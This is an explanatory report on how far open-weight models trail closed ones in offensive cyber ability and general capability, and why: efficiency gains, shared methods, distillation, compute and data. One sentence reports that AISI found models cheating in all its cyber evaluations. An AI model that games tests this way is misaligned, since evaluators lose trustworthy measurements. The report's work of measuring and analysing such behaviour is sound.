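Dated the way AISI dated GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 was no further behind closed models than GLM-5.2 had been on the same range, whether it is compared with the closed model it roughly matched or the first one known to have beaten it. Its 17 steps put it about level with Opus 4.6, which came out more than five months before Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. The first closed model known to have averaged more than 17 steps is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations three and a half months before K3's weights were published.

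American testers at CAISI had reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2, the model that AISI found to be four to seven months behind. They judged that it probably had the highest cyber ability of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary. Because of how the model was hosted, the agencies could run only some of their tests, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of skill. The agencies also switched off the closed models' safety filters so that refusals would not lower their scores. The comparison therefore covers what the models can do without the filters an ordinary customer would face.

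TechInformed points out that later steps in The Last Ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the most reliable closed models. But the range is easier to attack than a well-protected company would be, because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers deliberately included.

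Irregular, a private testing firm, found much the same pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the firm's long attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them at the end of 2025, and closed models had begun to solve some in early 2026, so the lag was roughly half a year. Kimi K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set of tests. The firm thinks open and closed models differ less in their knowledge of security than in their reliability over long tasks, which agrees with AISI's second explanation. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October Irregular found Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 scenarios at least once. This was the firm's best result for an open model, though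 GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer gap on 16 October 2026, using a version of its capability index built from cyber security tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. The newest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171.

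Epoch AI counted back from October, while AISI counted back from each open model's release. GLM-5.3 was available by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it. The first closed models to score above 160 date from April, so GLM-5.3 was less than five and a half months behind on its release. That is well within AISI's range, so the two estimates differ less than their headline results do.

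The evidence that open models are further behind in cyber security than in general capability is also weaker than it looks. Epoch AI put the gap in general capability at four months under its generous rule and six months under its stricter one. The six-month figure is the fairer comparison, and it is about the same as the cyber figure. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

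### Token limits and cost

Some people who use open-weight models for security work think AISI underrates these models. They mainly complain that a model that reasons at great length may reach the token limit before it has gone as far as it could.

AISI has found that raising token limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to move, according to a summary in its *Updates on AISI's work*. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, The Decoder reported. That is a closed model, but a tight limit holds back open models too. It makes their lag look too long only if they would gain more from extra tokens than closed models would.

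On the short tasks, there is good evidence that open models would not gain enough from a higher token limit to change the results. UK AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit, and with all 96 tasks in its collection. Each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

AISI reported no such check for the ranges, so the objection is stronger there. GLM-5.2 doesn't seem to have been held back by the token limit, since it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. Kimi K3 might have gone further with a higher limit, but so might the closed models, which were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI accepts that its set-up probably understates open models' capabilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

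A limit on spending would favour open models much more than a higher limit on tokens, because they are so much cheaper. AISI estimated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Type | One 100-million-token run on a range | One short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | $12.50 |
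| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The short-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair (Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro) solved every time. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, someone could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 70 times. Repetition would help only if the model sometimes got past the point where it usually stalls, and AISI did not test whether it does. AISI used other companies' services to run the open models, and their prices may differ from the developers' own.

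Cheating is another possible source of error. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. This would distort the measured lag if closed and open models cheat to different degrees.

### The December follow-up

AISI updated its estimate on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It judged that the gap "has broadly held" since July, while the cyber ability of openly available models had risen. On three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI treats as the closed frontier of June 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was roughly five months.

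The match is less certain than the headline suggests. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that on one range, called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of its ten runs and Mythos 5 finished two. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so either model could be considerably better than the other without the test revealing it. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same tools and set-up, that Mythos 5's safeguards were disabled, and that each successful run by Kimi cost about $42.

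Moonshot said that it had measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If the reduction worked, the model might have done even better without it, and part of the measured lag in cyber security is due to a choice that another company could make differently.

A week earlier, AISI had shown that the best closed models had again improved sharply. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could finish it. As in July, the best open-weight model was about five months behind by date and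 far behind the newest closed models in ability.

### The lag as preparation time

AISI cares about the lag mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. Until an open-weight model matches a closed one's ability to attack computer systems, organisations with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. AISI calls this interval "a preparation time" and concludes from its results that the interval is short.

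Mythos Preview is the best example so far. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Writing for Anthropic at the end of September, they judged that a similarly capable model, GLM-5.3, had arrived. That would make the preparation time a little over five months.

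Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so its judgement needs checking. Epoch AI's scores put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, which would mean that open-weight models had not quite caught up in October. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview was, AISI's December results suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up by 4 November. The time to prepare for this one important jump was therefore probably between five and seven months.

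However, defenders can't simply treat AISI's estimate of four to seven months as the time they have left to prepare. The estimate measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, while the preparation time for a new closed model is however long open-weight models will take to match it. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

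For most organisations, the usable time is also shorter than the lag. Those outside a restricted release get no help from the new model until its developer sells it more widely, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. A bank or hospital that takes six months to update its systems would have used nearly all the time that Mythos Preview's restricted release gave it, even if it started on the first day.

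## What lets open-weight developers catch up

How long defenders have to prepare depends on how quickly open-weight developers can reproduce a closed model's abilities, usually with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The experts the British government consulted in 2023 thought a shortfall like that would keep open models behind, and it has, but only by months.

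### Better algorithms

Suppose better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of $g$ each year. A developer with $R$ times less compute than the leader can then reproduce the leader's model after

$$t=\frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

years. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* reported in 2023 that better algorithms roughly halved compute requirements each year. At that rate, a tenfold shortfall takes log 10 / log 2 = 3.3 years to make up, and the best open-weight model of December 2026 would be about as good as GPT-4. The real ones are far better, so either efficiency has improved much faster than that or open developers have had other help.

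Efficiency has probably improved faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a two- to sixfold gain a year. Ho and colleagues compared individual models of similar capability and found a median gain of about tenfold a year, but their estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold and they called the method unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that gives its author's view rather than the group's, also gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

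The highest estimates come from Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast the requirement fell. The median was 16 times a year and a weighted average was nearly 60. Here is what the various rates imply for a tenfold shortfall, and for the 11.4-fold one in the example below:

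| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Tenfold shortfall | 11.4-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Better algorithms, as judged in 2023 | 3.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 3× | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 10× | All training, best guess | 12 months | 12.7 months |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 10 months | 10.5 months |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 6.7 months | 7.1 months |

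Only the last row comes near the four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, and it is still about three months longer.

The 60-fold figure is uncertain. Scher's rates for individual score levels range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under the post, a critic argued that the averages depended on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute inefficiently, making later models look much more efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic also pointed out that newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and use more compute when answering, which this analysis counts as a saving in training compute.

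Scher's figures measure how quickly anyone repeated a result with less compute, whether through better algorithms or other means, such as training on the outputs of the model that achieved it first. The catch-up estimate therefore already includes distillation and copied methods, and adding them separately would count them twice.

### Kimi K2.5 against GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 11.4 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-5. It labels the Kimi K2.5 estimate "likely" and the GPT-5 estimate "speculative". Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, 173 days after GPT-5, the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

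At ten times a year, efficiency improves about threefold in 173 days. This leaves a factor of 3.8 to explain. There are several candidates:

- **The compute estimate.** If OpenAI used half as much compute for GPT-5 as Epoch AI thinks, the unexplained factor falls to 1.9.
- **An incomplete match.** Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 points below GPT-5. The first open model to match GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, after 256 days, in which time efficiency would have improved fivefold. If Moonshot needed no more compute for K2.6 than for K2.5, the remaining factor is 2.3.
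- **Time between training and release.** OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues put the delay for Claude Fable 5 at 114 days at most. If GPT-5 waited the full 114 days and Moonshot published at once, methods had 287 days to improve instead of 173, and the factor is again 1.9.
- **Tuning to benchmarks.** Kimi K2.5 may be further behind GPT-5 than its score suggests.

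Any two of these could account for the whole difference, and so could distillation. But OpenAI's total compute advantage over Moonshot was probably larger than 11.4-fold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that "training compute" covers only the final training run, not experiments, and OpenAI was on track to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025.

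A second comparison doesn't rely on the speculative figure. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 matched the ECI score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model 93 days older, with about an eighth of the training compute. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, 93 days of progress would explain less than a twofold difference in compute. Either DeepSeek was more efficient than Anthropic at the time, or it had outside help, or Anthropic had spent much of its compute on abilities that the index doesn't measure.

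Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, trained with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a thirteenth of the estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI knew all its own methods and could train on the outputs of its best models, yet gpt-oss-120b scored nine points below GPT-5, at a level that OpenAI's o1 had passed eight months before. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had slightly more compute and was less than six months behind when it was released. OpenAI may not have tried to make gpt-oss-120b as strong as it could, and the score is uncertain by several points. Still, Moonshot did at least as well with a small amount of compute as a frontier laboratory had done half a year earlier, which suggests that it was missing little of the know-how.

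Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, offers a reason why a tenfold shortfall in compute hurts less than one might expect. Performance may rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase would add about the same number of points, even though the fifth takes ten thousand times as much additional compute as the first.

Whether followers get the full benefit of better algorithms is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and found that most of the gain since 2017 could have come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes are worth more to developers with more compute. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over the older design grew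 from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress is like this, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets less from each new idea.

But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists more than half a dozen methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot that the researchers never tested, and these are the methods that matter most for open-weight models.

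### Published methods and shared weights

Most strong open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design. The developer divides each large layer of the network into many smaller blocks, called experts, and trains a router to send each token to a few of them. The model can therefore store a great deal while using only a fraction of its weights at each step. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion per token, so training it takes roughly a tenth of the compute per token that a conventional model of the same size would need. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and uses eight of them per token, plus one that every token passes through. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer.

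DeepSeek published its design, so other developers could adopt it without repeating its failed experiments. Developers also use ideas from the "nanogpt speedrun", a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard on eight chips as fast as possible. One entry introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights during training, which Zhipu and Moonshot later used in GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 (METR, 2026). Moonshot added a safeguard against instability and trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. A method that makes a big training run less likely to fail greatly helps a developer that can afford only one.

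The most influential publication was DeepSeek's recipe for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. OpenAI had kept the method behind o1 to itself. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on a small set of worked solutions, then gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer $i$ received a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. DeepSeek then compared each answer with its group:

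$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was. DeepSeek saved compute by using the group's average instead. DeepSeek then had the model write many more solutions, fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

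According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, the technique improved early reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. After R1, any company with a good base model knew roughly how to get that improvement.

An open-weight developer could also start from someone else's base model. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models to reason and published the results. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have been building products on Chinese open models.

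OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can also read published methods, so these methods don't by themselves explain how open-weight developers catch up. Epoch AI points out that a method which helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. The exchange may even favour closed developers, since they learn from open ones and publish less in return.

Sharing probably helps open developers most by sparing them from duplicating one another's research. Laboratories use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so a company that can skip experiments cuts its largest use of compute. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from deliberately building on each other's work, while Silicon Valley's researchers pass on secrets in private conversation. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently can't train a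 model just by copying a recipe.

### Knowing that it can be done

Open developers also benefit from seeing which ideas work for the leaders. A company that releases a new kind of model can't easily hide that the idea behind it works. Its rivals can then put their people and chips into that idea and drop the alternatives, which the leader had to fund as well.

In a well-documented case from biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program in 2020. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built RoseTTAFold within about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90% on one measure of accuracy, with perhaps half the compute. Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, and Epoch AI's estimates, which are very rough for o1, suggest that R1 used a tenth as much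 compute as o1.

Cloutier and colleagues describe the whole history of open models in this way. A closed developer makes an advance, and other developers work out what it did and reproduce it. This fits the record of the gap, which widened suddenly with o1 and then shrank again. But it's hard to say how much of the speed of catching up comes from following. Several laboratories were already working on reasoning in 2024, and some would have succeeded without OpenAI's example.

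Even a developer that knows what to build needs time to train it. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run typically takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving. A developer that starts when a closed model appears, and needs a month or two to work out the method, would be four or five months behind on release, which is close to the measured lags. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days, but Moonshot built it on Kimi K3 instead of pre-training a new model, and must have started some of the work before the closed model's September release.

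### Distillation, step by step

In distillation, a developer trains its own model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). When the teacher is someone else's closed model, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects or writes prompts for the skills it wants, such as repairing software or using a web browser.
2. It sends them to the closed model through a programming interface or ordinary subscriptions, and saves the answers. For agentic tasks it also saves the sequence of commands.
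3. It removes bad answers. A program can run the code or check the final number, and another model can grade the rest.
4. It fine-tunes the student to produce the saved answers, token by token.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, so that the student also learns from its own attempts.

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it generates, which carries less information. That text is still very useful, because a strong model's answer includes the method as well as the result.

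DeepSeek's experiments with Qwen show how much a student model can learn. The first number in each row is how many weights the model uses per token, and the others are the percentages of problems it solved.

| Model | Weights used (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
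| Qwen, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

DeepSeek did this distillation with about 4 billion tokens of examples, less than 1/3,000 of the amount Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. In the table, the smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability on MATH but less than half of it on AIME and GPQA. Distillation transfers narrow skills much more easily than broad ability, which is one reason to distrust a student's score on a popular benchmark.

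### The dispute over distillation

American accusations go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same on a large scale. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable.

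On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said distillation from American models was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported, and described billions of tokens gathered over millions of exchanges. According to ExecutiveGov, they also said that distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap while cutting research and compute costs, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted.

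The companies allegedly spread their requests over cloud services, resellers, shared subscriptions and proxy networks to avoid detection and get round bans on Chinese users. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the advisory recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a student model's training data, but they would also harm any honest customer suspected by mistake.

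China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its embassy in Washington had responded to earlier accusations by saying that Beijing took protecting intellectual property very seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026).

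Developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, and even the American agencies call distillation a valid training method. It isn't illegal in itself, and the dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and using false accounts to get round a ban is hard to defend as standard practice. Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model, had a similar restriction on using outputs.

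Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models. Much of this evidence comes from the people doing the work, so it is a better sign that the practice is widespread than the accusations alone. It doesn't show how much worse the organisations' models would be without the practice.

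### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

Nobody has directly measured how much training on a rival's outputs helps open-weight developers catch up, so the available estimates are indirect. To measure it directly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the rival's outputs and once without, and compare the results on private tests.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a given broad level of capability with several times less compute, though not ten times less. One basis for this is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another basis is OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer weights than the originals. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to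 GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but mini models do considerably worse on tests of factual knowledge.

A several-fold saving is about as large as the remaining factor of 3.8 for Kimi K2.5. This suggests that the saving could explain that factor, but the other explanations fit equally well.

The volume of data is at least large enough to matter. MiniMax allegedly had 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each was 10,000 tokens long, as Lambert suggests, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models.

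The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* looks for traces of distillation in the model's test results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyber attacks, so a developer training a model on Claude's outputs would collect few examples of them. Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly at writing attacks, as one would expect of a model trained without those examples. Later evidence weakens this argument. Measured in months, open models are not clearly further behind in cyber security than in general ability, and in AISI's December tests Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated attacks. If the filters worked, Moonshot must have taught Kimi K3.1 Pro most of those skills some other way.

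One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the technical evidence better, because DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own methods account for part of their efficiency. Models trained by distillation also still need reinforcement learning, for which the developer must build its own practice tasks and pay for its own compute.

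Distillation may also be becoming less useful. Lambert thinks it explains much of the catch-up so far but matters less as models learn more from their own trial and error. The practical reason, according to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, is that developers could train directly on a chatbot's complete answers, but the valuable part of training an agent is now the collection of simulated workplaces in which it practises, which customers never see. Kratsios likewise argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Open-weight models have still come closer to the frontier since then, at least on public tests.

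### Why companies give the weights away

A developer could use all these methods and still keep its model closed. It publishes the weights because it expects to benefit, and for a company behind the frontier the most obvious benefit is attention. Few customers would pay full price for a closed model that is six months out of date, but many will try one they can download and change. Interconnects points out that a single good release can win users without a sales team or a marketing campaign, and that AI companies have raised a lot of money after achieving less. DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded other developers to publish weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

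A developer that publishes a model's weights can still sell the model as a service. Moonshot and Zhipu sell popular coding subscriptions for models that anyone could run without them, since most programmers would rather pay a modest monthly fee than rent the chips. Demand for hosted open models is high. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026. But other companies can host a developer's model and keep the revenue, which is why Moonshot's licence requires large sellers to negotiate a share.

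A free model creates customers for companies that sell computing. According to Interconnects, Nvidia has the clearest motive, because people who build on open models buy its chips, and working with them helps it learn what to design next. Amazon's business suggests a similar motive for giving away Ergo, an expensive model. Amazon rents out computers, and most businesses that want to run a large model have to rent some. It also sells access to Kimi K3 under a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot, and owes Moonshot nothing when a customer chooses Ergo instead.

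Governments also have reason to want open models, because a country that has the weights can keep running a model on its own machines even if it loses access to a foreign company's service. Lambert expects most nations to start with open models for this reason, since few can afford to compete at the frontier. France's Mistral, which released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, is well placed to serve European customers who want neither an American service nor a Chinese model. Nationality is also a selling point in the United States, where Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model.

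A closed developer can release an open model with little risk to sales of its best one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Customers who can't send their data to an outside service can run gpt-oss themselves. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later with a nine-point lead, so anyone who needed its best model still had to pay. A release like this adds a useful open model but doesn't reduce the lag. The lag shrinks when a company has reason to publish the strongest model it can make, as Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have had while trying to win users from better-known American rivals. Interconnects expresses doubt that such reasons justify paying for frontier training. In its view, very few businesses earn enough from open models to justify the cost.

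## What may keep closed models ahead

Closed developers have more money, chips and customers than open-weight developers. A constant advantage would keep open models a constant number of months behind. The lag would grow only if the advantage grew or open-weight developers lost something they now rely on.

### Computing power

In *Kimi K3*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls that researchers at Moonshot were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have the computing power of a few thousand H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips. He adds that Chinese developers have raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones.

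American export controls make the shortage worse. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*). Exporters of the chips it does allow must certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But in May 2026 a Chinese company could still legally rent the banned chips from data centres abroad, including in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services.

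The US Commerce Department moved against such rentals in November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American chipmakers also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get them. The rule came too late to affect any model released by early December.

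How fast a growing compute advantage would lengthen the lag depends on how quickly methods improve. Suppose the leader's advantage grows by a factor of $k$ each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of $g$ each year. The lag then grows every year by

$$\Delta t=\frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

years. If the advantage doubles every year and efficiency improves tenfold, the lag grows by 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, every year. Over 2023, 2024 and 2025 that would have added almost 11 months.

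General tests show nothing that large, although the study of 17 benchmarks found that the gap grew somewhat after DeepSeek-R1. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert is surprised that the closed models' lead did not grow, given the differences in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

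One reason may be that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their chips for training. That advantage shrinks as their models become popular. Moonshot, for example, had to pause new subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3.

Chips also help only if a developer uses them well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Grok figure is speculative, but even if it is far off, xAI used vastly more compute for a slightly higher score. American open-weight developers, whom the export controls don't restrict, have done worse than Chinese ones. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put the American developers eight to nine months behind the closed frontier before Amazon released Ergo, and the Chinese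 developers four to six months behind.

### Data that open developers cannot copy

When a programmer uses a closed agent to repair software, the agent's developer may be able to see the whole job, including where the programmer rejected or corrected the work. The developer could use that record to train its next model. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can dominate.

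An open-weight developer usually learns nothing from customers who run the model themselves. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them, so Alibaba earns nothing from one of its most visible American users and presumably gets no training data either.

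Closed developers can also afford to buy more data. Interconnects puts Anthropic's data budgets in the billions of dollars and says China's data industry is far behind. Some of this money pays for simulated workplaces where agents practise. Interconnects expects large gaps in specialised work such as law and health care, where the useful material isn't on the public web. But in coding, anyone can collect public programs and automatically check whether a fix works.

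If this is right, open models should be closest in coding and further behind elsewhere. The results fit this fairly well. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, eight closed models scored above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Lambert noted that open models were furthest behind on some of the science tests. But much scientific writing is public, so private data can't be the whole explanation. Lambert thinks that scores now depend heavily on whether a developer has built practice tasks similar to the test, and that not every open developer can build them in many fields at once.

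User feedback has not yet given closed developers an obvious lead in coding agents, where they have the most of it. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Seventeen months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by Moonshot's own figures. Feedback may improve qualities that tests miss. Lambert finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, and says OpenAI and Anthropic now care much more about internal uses and large customers than about public rankings.

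Developers of open models have some private data too. Moonshot and Zhipu can learn from their coding subscribers, and some developers may be able to buy practice tasks after a delay. Ngor Luong, writing for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that using open models across China's factories generates industrial data that American chip controls don't restrict. That data should help a model run a production line, but it's less clear that it would help with legal research.

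### AI that speeds up its developers' research

If AI makes a laboratory's researchers faster, they can build a better model sooner, and that model can make them faster still. Closed developers have the strongest models for this work, including some that nobody else can use. This advantage could keep growing, unlike a fixed advantage in chips.

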